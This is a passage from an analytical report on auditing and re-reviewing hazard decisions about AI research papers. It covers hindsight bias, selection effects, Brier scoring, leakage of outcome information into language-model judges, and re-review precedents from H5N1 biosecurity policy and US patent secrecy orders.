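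Hiding one paper's outcome may not be enough to prevent hindsight bias, though. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 finding by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur. People estimated values for a set of objects and later tried to recall their estimates. The recalled estimates shifted towards the truth even when people had learned the true values only for other objects of the same kind. So knowing how image generators developed may still bias a judge who has never heard of LoRA.

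### The papers nobody discusses

Even unbiased judges would misjudge past reviews if they saw only famous papers. In the years when scaling laws and chain-of-thought prompting appeared, thousands of other papers also fitted curves to training results or proposed new ways to word a prompt, but had no lasting influence. Their reviewers were right to clear them, but those decisions are rarely written about.

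A list of famous misses can't show how often reviewers err, because every case on it is an error by definition. Two teams could each review 10,000 papers and have ten misses that everyone in the field can name, yet differ in how many errors they made overall.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous papers cleared (the famous misses) | 10 | 10 |
| Hazardous papers flagged | 2 | 90 |
| Harmless papers flagged | 20 | 3,000 |
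| Share of hazardous papers caught | 17% | 90% |

The two teams' lists of misses look equally bad, even though team A caught hardly any of the hazardous papers and team B caught nearly all of them. The lists also don't show that team B raised 150 times as many false alarms as team A.

Such lists also produce false warning signs. Suppose all ten of team A's misses described methods that worked better on larger models, but so did 800 harmless papers. A rule that flagged every paper with this feature would be correct for about one in 80 of them. Yet in hindsight, someone looking only at the misses would think the reviewers should have noticed the feature. Telling a useful warning sign from a common feature of the research requires counting the forgotten harmless papers too.

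Arguments for more openness have the same problem. People who think reviewers are too cautious often cite GPT-2, but that case, like LoRA, was selected because of how it turned out, and one famous false alarm doesn't show how often warnings are false.

### When the warnings were on record

A laboratory that cleared a paper carelessly also has an incentive to use hindsight bias as an excuse. It can claim that nobody could have foreseen the misuse and cite fifty years of psychology research in support. But sometimes people already knew about the risks, as with the deepfake risks that NeurIPS reviewers overlooked in 2021. Even in the flood experiment, the evidence included a memorandum that warned of the danger and recommended that the city consider an operator.

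Outcomes can also be legitimate evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey accept that when we know little else, it is reasonable to suspect that a bad result came from a bad decision, especially if the people responsible have a motive to hide what they knew. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have not systematically considered when an outcome is useful evidence about the decision that led to it.

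Suppose half of all laboratories review carefully and clear 30% of hazardous papers, while the other half review carelessly and clear 90%. If both kinds see equally many hazardous papers, the careless laboratories account for three quarters of those cleared. It is therefore reasonable to investigate a laboratory that clears a hazardous paper, but a quarter of the laboratories investigated for this reason would have done nothing wrong.

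The files may contain a warning, but a warning alone doesn't show that the reviewer was at fault. Somebody has warned about almost every kind of AI research, and some warnings, like those about adversarial examples and self-driving cars, have not come true. An auditor should ask whether the warning was specific, whether the reviewer saw it, and how many similar warnings proved wrong. The strongest evidence against a reviewer is that other people, judging at the time or without knowing the outcome, thought the danger was serious, because hindsight bias can't have affected their view.

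### How to audit past reviews

An audit can deal with most of these problems if the auditors take the following steps in order.

1. Fix the question and the period before looking at any outcomes. The question might be whether a paper contributed to documented serious misuse within five years of publication, with a written rule for how direct the contribution must be. The five years must be over for every paper in the audit.
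2. Take the known hazardous papers and draw harmless ones at random from the same venue, year and kind of research, perhaps 19 for each hazardous one. If the venue published 10,000 papers and 10 were hazardous, the audit would cover 200 papers.
3. Collect only records from the time of the review: the version of the paper that the reviewer saw, the reviewer's notes, and the models, tools and prices then available. Later versions and citation counts reveal too much.
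4. Give these records to judges who do not know the outcomes, and ask the same question about every paper. Specialists will recognise the famous papers, so the auditors should ask judges which ones they know and set those answers aside. Judges from a neighbouring field may recognise fewer papers, at some cost in expertise.
5. Have the judges give a probability for each paper, and score those probabilities against what happened. Then compare the judges' views of each paper with the original reviewer's decision.

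If most of the judges see a serious danger in a paper that the reviewer cleared, the reviewer can't dismiss criticism as hindsight. The reviewer was probably not at fault if hardly any of them see one.

Hazardous papers make up 5% of the audit, compared with 0.1% of the papers a reviewer would normally see, so the auditors have to adjust the probabilities before applying them to the whole field. They kept all the hazardous papers but only about one in 53 of the harmless ones, which multiplies the odds that a paper is hazardous by about 53. If a judge who knows the mix gives a paper a 50% chance of being hazardous, this corresponds to about 2% among all 10,000 papers.

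### Scoring the probabilities

The usual measure for the last step is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is

*(p − y)²*

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average, and lower is better. Suppose three judges assess five papers, of which only the first led to serious misuse.

| Paper | Led to misuse? | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
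|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | No | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | No | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | No | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | No | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.092** | **0.20** | **0.25** |

Judge A's error on the first paper is (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. The other four errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, so the average is 0.092. A laboratory that withheld only papers with a probability above one half would have published the first paper on the advice of either A or B. Counting misses would make A and B look equally bad, but the Brier score gives A credit for ranking the dangerous paper highest.

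When hazards are very rare, the score barely rewards informed judgment. In the earlier example of 10 hazardous papers among 10,000, someone who gave every paper a probability of zero would score 0.00100. Reviewers who correctly gave their flagged papers 1.4% and the rest 0.03% would score 0.00099. This is another reason to include extra hazardous papers in the audit and to compare each judge with someone who gives every paper the same probability.

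### Can a language model judge without knowing the ending?

Human judges who know AI well enough to assess a paper from 2021 probably also know what happened next. Training a language model only on text from before 2021 would keep that knowledge out of it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions several families of models that researchers have trained with a different cut-off for each year from 2000 to 2024. In principle, the 2020 model could review LoRA and the 2021 model could review chain-of-thought prompting.

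Developers can check that such a model's knowledge stops at its cut-off. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained a separate model from scratch for each year and measured how well it predicted texts from different dates. As expected, predictions became steadily worse after the cut-off. But these models are far weaker than the best current ones. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces a series of such models that can follow instructions, and acknowledges that limiting their training text also limits their performance. It compares them with chat models of about two or three billion parameters, and models of that size are unlikely to be good judges of a new research method.

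An alternative is to tell a strong modern model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. The models did much better on questions whose answers were already public when the models were trained. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap. A similar instruction helped Fischhoff's students even less. They kept about 85% of the hindsight effect, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

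Li and colleagues found that models could avoid mentioning later events while their forecasts still benefited from knowing about them, so reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Models trained to reason at length produced the cleanest reasoning, but their forecasts benefited more. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a stricter method, in which software splits the reasoning into separate claims, checks the date of each, and bases the forecast only on those that pass. This should remove open references to later events, but knowledge of the outcome could still affect which claims the model makes.

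### How the answers leak

Researchers who test forecasting models on past events have found several other ways that information about the outcome can reach the judge, and most would also affect an audit of hazard reviews. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows that the choice of question can reveal the answer. Suppose a model is tested in 2025 on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If the test includes only questions whose answers are known, the model can deduce that she did not, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, if an audit in 2026 already has an answer to whether a 2021 paper led to misuse within ten years, that answer must be yes. The audit must therefore include only papers for which the full ten years have passed.

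The wording of a question can also reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues found that questions written after the event are often so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand. An auditor who asks whether LoRA could help hobbyists make deepfakes of particular people has already identified the misuse, which is the hardest part of the reviewer's work.

Leaks also come through search engines. A judge may need to look up which tools existed at the time, and most researchers limit such searches by date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on about 390 forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off. Some websites had updated old pages, and others showed recent headlines beside an old article. On questions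 where a page gave away the answer, a model that read the pages with major leaks had a Brier score of 0.11 (lower is better), compared with 0.24 when it read only clean pages. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or searching stored copies of the web from the right date.

Better filters reduce leaks but don't stop them all. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found that 1.37% stated later facts. If leaks are independent, a judge who reads 50 such results has about an even chance of seeing at least one.

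Even a model's stated training cut-off may be wrong. Paleka and colleagues found signs that a version of GPT-4o had information about an event in November 2023, although its stated cut-off was October. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off.

The effect of leakage on a model's score is hard to measure. The usual check compares the model's performance on events before and after its cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied a similar check to five leading models, using only questions settled after their cut-offs, so that none could have memorised the answers. The check still suggested leakage in four of the five. Those four had done better on earlier questions because a model knows more about the period just before an event when the event is close to its cut-off, which is a legitimate advantage. Zhang and Stadie prove that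 scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage, so an auditor needs another comparison, such as with a similar model that could not have seen the answers.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can remove most of a language model's error. Suppose that, without knowing the outcome, a model would give a paper that was later misused a 10% chance of misuse, for a squared error of 0.81. If that memory moves its estimate halfway to certainty, to 55%, the error falls by three quarters, to about 0.20. Under Zhang and Stadie's model, leakage distorts scores most for outcomes that surprised people and that the training text covered heavily. Famous misses fit both conditions, so language models are least trustworthy on the papers that people most want to ask about. They would be more useful for judging obscure papers, or as a second opinion alongside human judges.

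### Forecasts written down in advance

This reconstruction is unnecessary if people record their forecasts before the outcome. In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. The paper covers mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that might contribute to a major terrorist attack using AI, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. If one does occur, people can consult the written predictions instead of relying on the forecasters' memories.

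The predictions would be a small sample even then. All nine concern a single event, so one unexpected feature of the attack could make several of them wrong at once. If no attack occurs, nobody can score them. The forecasters also chose a dramatic subject, as people usually do when they publish predictions.

A laboratory could avoid selecting papers by their outcomes if it recorded a probability of misuse for every paper it reviews, however unremarkable, along with a definition of misuse and a date for checking the outcome. This would take a reviewer a few minutes per paper. Several laboratories could pool their records to gather enough cases of misuse to measure how accurate the forecasts were. Each could also save a copy of a current open-weight model, which in 2031 will still contain no information about what happened to the papers after today.

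## How would re-review work, and what could it still change?

A forecast of misuse can prevent harm only if someone revisits it in time to act. In its 2021 white paper, Partnership on AI warned that hazard reviews could create a false sense of security. Even careful reviewers overlook consequences, and those who believe their list of hazards is complete may stop looking. Partnership on AI worried most about reviews treated as a "one-shot" effort. It wanted reflection to continue as the research progressed and researchers got better at anticipating its effects, but it set no schedule for this and didn't say who should do it.

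A re-review is a second hazard review of an earlier decision, held on a set date or after a specified event.

### Who has proposed it?

Few detailed proposals for re-review exist. The earliest explicit one seems to be from 2019, when Ovadya and Whittlestone gave "periodic evaluation" a few lines in a long list of ways to release risky research. Researchers would hold a result back and reassess it at intervals, for example every two months, as defences improved, or wait for an event, such as another group replicating the work.

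The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggested that publishers record the papers they reject as too risky, track their false positives and adjust. Re-review would help identify false positives by providing some evidence of which rejected papers were harmless. If a withheld paper comes out three years later and no harm follows, either the first decision was a false alarm or defences have since improved enough to prevent harm.

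Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers findings that could speed up the development of highly capable AI. The company reviews the policy every quarter, along with the lists of who may know about each project, but it sets no date for reconsidering any particular secret.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes the most detailed procedure. A committee would sign a five-part record whenever researchers withhold something. The record would state who could misuse the material and how, how plausible and harmful that misuse would be, what could reduce the risk, how much to disclose, and a date or condition for reviewing the decision. If any part were missing, the committee would have a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would give the date, the kind of material withheld and the names of those who signed. Anyone could contest a restriction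 that continued past its review date. A new committee would then decide, and at least half its members would have to be new to the case.

Navaie wrote this for research on AI safety, but it would work for other basic research. Its main limitation is that, like periodic evaluation, it applies only to withheld results. Both can correct a false alarm but not a miss, because nobody reopens a decision to publish. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions flagging papers after publication, though mainly to propose safeguards against people who flag out of prejudice.

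Proposals in neighbouring areas go further. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes that biosecurity researchers score the probability and impact of misuse before, during and after a project. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls for continuous evaluation of AI products already in use. Nobody appears to have published a comparable procedure for AI papers that reviewers have cleared.

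### Why release is hard to reverse

The proposals understandably concentrate on withheld results, because a laboratory can release a withheld result at any time but can't recall a published one. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this asymmetry an "access ratchet". Conjecture tells its staff to assume that anything they share publicly will stay public.

The best evidence comes from datasets, which should be easier to withdraw than ideas because a user needs the files. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan followed two collections of images of people, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, whose creators took them down in April 2019 after criticism over privacy. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers citing them, researchers still used MS-Celeb-1M 54 times and DukeMTMC 73 times in 2020, counting the offshoots of each. Copies of MS-Celeb-1M remained on file-sharing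 sites, and 20 online repositories still offered models trained on it. Taking down the official website also removed the licence, which had forbidden redistributing the data.

The creators had not clearly told people to stop using either dataset, so a better withdrawal might have achieved more. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *Caring for Datasets*, found other datasets that kept circulating after their creators had withdrawn them, and proposed a standard way to withdraw a dataset. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025), which draws on records of 39,449 retracted papers, finds that retracted papers also go on affecting later work for years through citations.

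Withholding isn't perfectly reversible either. A year lost to delay can't be recovered, and secrets leak. Conjecture calculates that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%.

### What is a year's wait worth?

Delaying an irreversible choice has value when the alternative can be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about building on wild land, which people can do later but can't easily reverse.

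Suppose that after a first review, there is still a 10% chance that a paper's result is hazardous. Suppose also that publishing a hazardous result does 100 units of harm, delaying a harmless one by a year does 2, and suppressing a harmless one permanently does 20.

| Decision | Cost if harmless (90%) | Cost if hazardous (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Suppress for good | 20 | 0 | 18 |
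| Wait a year, then re-review | 2 | 0 if caught, 100 if not | 1.8, plus 10 × the share of hazards not caught |

If *s* is the share of hazardous results that the re-review catches, waiting beats publishing when

*1.8 + 10 × (1 − s) < 10*

which means that *s* must be above 18%. Waiting always beats permanent suppression here, since it costs 11.8 even if the re-review catches nothing.

The 18% bar is low partly because the example assumes that re-review never raises a false alarm. If re-review permanently suppresses a share *f* of harmless results, the loss from waiting grows by 16.2 × *f*, and the bar rises quickly.

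| Harmless results wrongly suppressed at re-review | Share of hazards it must catch for waiting to beat publishing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 99% |

A re-reviewer who guesses can never catch enough hazards to meet the threshold. For example, someone who suppresses 30% of papers at random catches 30% of the hazards, but would need to catch 67%.

The example also assumes that nobody else publishes the result. If another group does, the delay sets the laboratory back without preventing the harm. If the chance of this is 50%, the re-review must catch at least 36% of hazards for waiting to be worthwhile, assuming no false alarms. If the chance is above 82%, waiting is not worthwhile even if the re-review is perfect. Other groups may well publish. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) reports that when mathematicians were asked whether they would publish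 a fast way to factor large numbers, which could break much encryption, they typically said they would post it online immediately.

The 10% chance of hazard matters even more. In the earlier example of 10,000 papers, a flagged paper had only a 1.4% chance of being hazardous. With the values used here, publishing such a paper does 1.4 units of expected harm, while waiting does almost 2, before counting any hazards the re-review misses. Even with a perfect re-review, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of hazard is above about 2%. So delay makes sense only for the few papers about which reviewers have specific worries, unless the possible harm is much more than 50 times the harm from a year's delay.

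Finally, waiting a year helps only if new evidence of danger emerges in that time. The image generator that made LoRA useful for deepfakes appeared fourteen months after LoRA, so a re-review at twelve months would probably have cleared the paper again. OpenAI's first reasoning model came more than two and a half years after chain-of-thought prompting. The laboratory could wait longer, but if each extra year adds another 2 to the loss from delay, re-review must catch a further 18% of the hazards for that year to be worthwhile. The loss from a year's delay might also be far more than 2 for a method as widely useful as LoRA or chain-of-thought prompting.

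### Dates or triggers?

Reviews on fixed dates are simple and don't depend on anyone noticing a change, but they are poorly suited to the pace of AI. If reviews are a year apart and a missing complement can arrive at any time, it will be available for six months, on average, before the next review. For LoRA, yearly reviews would have fallen two months before the image generator's release and ten months after it.

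The alternative is a trigger, an event that reopens the decision whenever it occurs.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A new generation of models | GPT-6 Astra succeeding GPT-5.6 Sol | Happens often, and most releases change nothing for a given paper |
| A model passing a capability test | An AI breaking into the Zero Energy network | Someone must have built a test of the relevant ability |
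| Recorded misuse | The first deepfakes on Reddit | Harm has already begun, and many cases go unrecorded |
| A fall in cost | A working attack on Firefox for about $1,000 | Someone has to keep track of prices |

A capability test is probably the best trigger for re-reviewing research on hacking, because good tests exist and the lag before downloadable models catch up leaves time to act. A scaling law or a new training method may have no obvious test.

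Face recognition shows how a trigger could work over a longer period. Peng and colleagues also studied Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of photographs that researchers released in 2007 to test whether software could tell if two pictures showed the same person. In 2010 the best program was right 84.5% of the time on the easiest version of the task, which was too low for most products. Accuracy later reached 99.9%. Only 3 of the 38 results on the dataset's website from before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. The website had no warning against using the dataset to judge commercial systems until 2019. A rule requiring re-review when accuracy passed 95%, or when the website listed results from ten companies, would have raised the issue years earlier.

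A laboratory can use both methods, with triggers for the changes that reviewers can name and a date as a backstop for the rest.

### Which decisions should be reopened?

Suppose a laboratory publishes 500 papers a year and re-reviews each one every year for five years. Once five years of papers have accumulated, it must do 2,500 re-reviews a year, five times the number of first reviews. If it re-reviews only the 5% that reviewers flagged, it does 125 a year. But most papers that become hazardous later looked harmless at first, so re-reviewing only flagged papers would miss them.

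Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a paper by the family of models and methods likely to follow from it, because researchers may fail to foresee a misuse that depends on further improvements to the work. Grouping papers in this way would also make re-review take less work. A laboratory with 40 papers on cheap fine-tuning could ask once a year what people now do with it, and reopen individual papers only if the answer is worrying.

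It could also file each paper under the complements it lacks. When a complement becomes available, someone looks it up and reopens the papers listed there. The first reviewer therefore has to record more than a verdict. Navaie's five parts are a good start, but a cleared paper also needs a record of the misuses the reviewer considered, what each would still need, the events that should reopen the decision, and which parts of the work the laboratory has not released. Without these notes, the second reviewer has to reconstruct the first one's reasoning, at the risk of hindsight bias.

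Reviewers don't need remarkable foresight to write these notes. The LoRA researchers expected the method to work beyond language models, so a reviewer could have written "reopen when someone uses this on images or sound" without thinking of deepfakes. Hobbyists used it on images in late 2022. The re-review would have come only as the misuse was beginning, but still years before anyone counted the results.

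### Who would do the work, and who would pay?

A company can assign re-review to staff who are still there a year later. This is harder for a conference because its committee usually disbands after the event and the students who wrote the papers move on. Partnership on AI notes that peer reviewers are already overstretched and not directly paid, and that outside experts may have no employer to pay for their time. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest funding institutions that would find experts and possibly pay them. Neither group sets aside money for second reviews.

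Re-review need not be expensive. If each one takes two hours at $100 an hour, the laboratory with 500 papers a year would spend $500,000 a year to reopen everything and $25,000 to reopen only flagged papers. For academic work, the most practical source of money is probably the funder of the original research, which will still exist in five years and could reserve a small part of each grant. Making authors pay would be a mistake. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that the field already undervalues their work, and that having to maintain datasets indefinitely might discourage people from making them.

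AI may make the workload grow much faster than any budget. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project whose agents produced mathematical and scientific results faster than the researchers could check them. The researchers published the unreviewed drafts, arguing that holding work back until it is polished makes sense when results are scarce. They were discussing checks for correctness, but a hazard review would face the same backlog. It is unclear how general the problem is. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that researchers who use AI tend to produce more papers, but describes the size of the added burden on reviewers as uncertain.

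Software could do some of the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that authorities check high-risk organisations' results before publication, possibly using automated classifiers to save time. Re-review seems better suited to automation than first review, at least where the records are good. It is easier to check whether a downloadable model can now do what a reviewer specified in 2026 than to judge whether a new paper is dangerous.

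### What can a laboratory still change after publication?

If a re-review finds that a published paper has become hazardous, the finding itself is out of reach, but other things may not be.

- **Unreleased code, weights or data.** The laboratory can keep them back, or share them only with researchers it has vetted. This matters most when rebuilding them takes rare skill or a great deal of computation.
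- **Hosted access.** If users reach a model through the company's own servers, the company can add safeguards, block particular uses or shut the model down. It loses this control over any copy that people have downloaded.
- **Follow-up papers.** Researchers can drop a planned improvement, or review it more strictly than they reviewed the first paper.
- **Warnings to defenders.** The laboratory can tell the people who would have to respond, such as software vendors, other AI developers or the websites that host models.

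Changing the licence has less effect. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found that only 3 of 21 repositories offering models trained on the dataset applied the same restriction to those models.

For basic research, warnings are often the most useful item on the list. After a re-review of chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, for example, Google could have told other developers to repeat their safety tests with the new prompts. Microsoft could have warned model-sharing websites about LoRA. One of them, Civitai, might then have banned models of real people in 2023 instead of 2025, though a warning can't force a website to act.

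### Would temporary secrecy become permanent?

People who value openness may fear that "not yet" will turn into "never". The forum post *thoughts on the weapon of openness* describes how this could happen. The gains from secrecy are quick and easy to see, while the harms build up slowly and are hard to notice from inside, so an organisation keeps its secrets long after they have stopped being useful. This is speculation, but Conjecture's rules also make secrecy easier to start than to end. Anyone there can ask to make a new project secret, and the default is to agree. Making a private project public requires the consent of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If five members each have an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is only 59%.

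The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warns that people with a stake in a model could also use cautious release as a pretext to suppress research that exposes its flaws. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because they can't replicate work they haven't seen.

Drift would remove most of the advantage of waiting. If re-reviewers renew the restriction on a harmless result four times out of five, the result stays secret for five years on average. If each of those years counts as a loss of 2, the expected loss from waiting in the example rises from 1.8 to 9, nearly as much as from publishing at once, even if the re-reviews catch every hazard.

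The simplest remedy is to let a restriction expire unless a committee renews it for reasons that are still valid. Navaie's procedure lets critics contest an overdue restriction, but it doesn't make expiry the default. Automatic expiry has a serious drawback, because a mistaken release is permanent, whereas a committee can correct a mistaken renewal the following year. If each yearly re-review had a 30% chance of wrongly releasing a hazardous result, there would be a 66% chance that the result was public after three re-reviews. Expiry is therefore a sensible default for moderate hazards, but for the few results that could contribute to mass casualties, the burden of proof should stay with those who want to publish.

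### Could a second look draw attention to old papers?

Most papers that could help an attacker go unread, and re-reviewing one may draw attention to it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an attention hazard, in which a person with bad intentions learns that an idea is worth pursuing. Conjecture advises its staff to take care when making public information secret again, because trying to hide something can make more people look for it (the Streisand effect).

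A visible re-review can draw attackers' attention to a paper. If every paper is re-reviewed on a fixed date, the review reveals nothing, but one that follows a trigger suggests that somebody is worried, so laboratories should hold those quietly. Public records can also attract attackers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wants publishers to keep an open list of rejected papers, with the reasons for each rejection, to expose prejudice. For papers rejected as dangerous, that list would also show attackers what to look for. Navaie's log reveals less because it gives the kind of material withheld but not its content, though this also leaves critics less to check.

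### Is it the same weak foresight, used twice?

Reviewers who can't foresee misuse the first time wouldn't do better the second time with the same information. They might even do worse, because each extra review is another chance to make a mistake. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of harmless papers and their errors are independent, a harmless paper that goes through five reviews has a 23% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

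A re-review helps only if something has changed that the reviewer can observe. In 2021, a reviewer judging LoRA's effect on images had to imagine a generator that did not exist. By the end of 2022, the reviewer could download one, train it on a few photographs of a consenting colleague and look at the result. Reviewers are worst at predicting when the complementary technology will arrive and how good it will be, and a re-review at that point lets them test it instead. They must still predict how many people will misuse the method and how much harm those people will do, which is difficult given that forecasters misjudged even the short trial of beginners in a virology laboratory.

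The first reviewers may also defend their original decision. Navaie's rule that half of a new committee must come from outside the case reduces this problem, but the new committee may then reverse a decision only because its members are different people. Two NeurIPS committees that read the same papers rarely flagged the same ones. A laboratory can guard against such reversals by asking the new committee to name what has changed since the first review, and by keeping the original decision if the committee can't.

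## What do existing systems of repeated review show?

Partnership on AI pointed AI researchers to biosecurity and cybersecurity as fields that already had procedures for publishing risky work. Those fields also have ways to reopen a decision about risk, as do patent law, medical ethics and AI regulation. The records of these systems give some idea of how often a second review changes a decision and how much work it takes, though none of them was designed for basic AI papers.

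### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, read two unpublished papers on H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had sent one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had sent the other to *Nature*. Both groups had created mutated viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. In December the board recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to misuse the research.

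Three months later the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes what had changed. The two groups had presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting in February, then revised their papers. The board also heard new evidence about how the virus was evolving in the wild and received a classified security briefing.

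The board's majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka believed this second point had influenced the board. His group had explained that a key protein in circulating viruses needed very few more mutations to support airborne spread. That makes surveillance more urgent, but it also suggests that an attacker would have less to change.

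The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about the facts. They thought Fouchier's viruses appeared to be as lethal as the original strain, so the paper could help someone misuse the work in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. In a letter that April, board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the outcome they got. If he was right, the reversal is weaker evidence that new information corrected a mistake.

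The redaction advised in December also made sense only if health officials and scientists with a good reason could still get the missing details. In March the board found that there was still no workable way to share them, so it was choosing between full publication and a compromise that nobody could carry out. A laboratory that plans to share withheld code only with vetted researchers should set up a way to do so before relying on that option.

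New evidence prompted this re-review, and the reviewers could question the researchers. But the 18 voting members spent two days on two papers, or 18 working days per paper, not counting preparation or the time of the experts who briefed them. A laboratory that reviewed 500 papers a year this way would need about 40 full-time reviewers.

The board's standard would also suit basic AI research poorly. Under it, the board supports unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a "significant and near-term risk", or the danger is so great that no benefit could justify it. LoRA would have passed easily in 2021. The standard leaves later dangers to a later review, but the board's advice on the two papers didn't set a date for one, and the papers would already be public before it took place.

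### Repeated review of pathogen research

The day before the board announced its reversal, the US government launched a policy requiring federal agencies to regularly review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The government added further policies in 2014 and 2017, then combined them in 2024.

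The combined policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to review the new one at least every four years. In September Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

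*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the results could seriously harm society. A new central body must review experiments that might do so, and should finish within 90 days where practicable. Once a project has funding, its institution must check at least once a year that the safeguards are still adequate. Researchers must also watch for changes, and stop work if "the research or context changes" in a way that increases the risk.

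The word "context" is useful because it covers cases where the experiment stays the same but a complement to it arrives. The policy also lets the central body look for missed risks by randomly auditing, each year, up to 25% of the declarations in which researchers said their project carried no such risk. Most proposals for re-reviewing AI research have no equivalent audit, because they would reopen only decisions to withhold something.

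But the policy mainly governs experiments and largely stops applying once they end. It only suggests that journals consider stricter review of risky manuscripts, and it sets no date for reconsidering a published paper. It also doesn't ban purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. A White House group is to monitor AI in biology instead.

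There is no record yet of how often these reviews change a decision, but the transition has already interrupted research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects the agency had flagged would stay paused until it issued its own requirements. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue theirs, although another passage of the policy gives departments 180 days. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

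So a temporary pause has lasted well over a year, probably without anyone deciding that tuberculosis research should wait that long. The pause had no end date and could end only after officials finished other work. The rules that replace it may not be much clearer. Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict. ASM, a society of microbiologists, objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

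### Secrecy orders that hardly ever lapse

American patent law has the kind of automatic expiry that might prevent such drift. If a government agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, which blocks both publication and the patent. An order lasts one year (USPTO, 2025), but the office can renew it for up to a year at a time if an agency gives notice that the national interest still requires secrecy.

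The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the numbers for each fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

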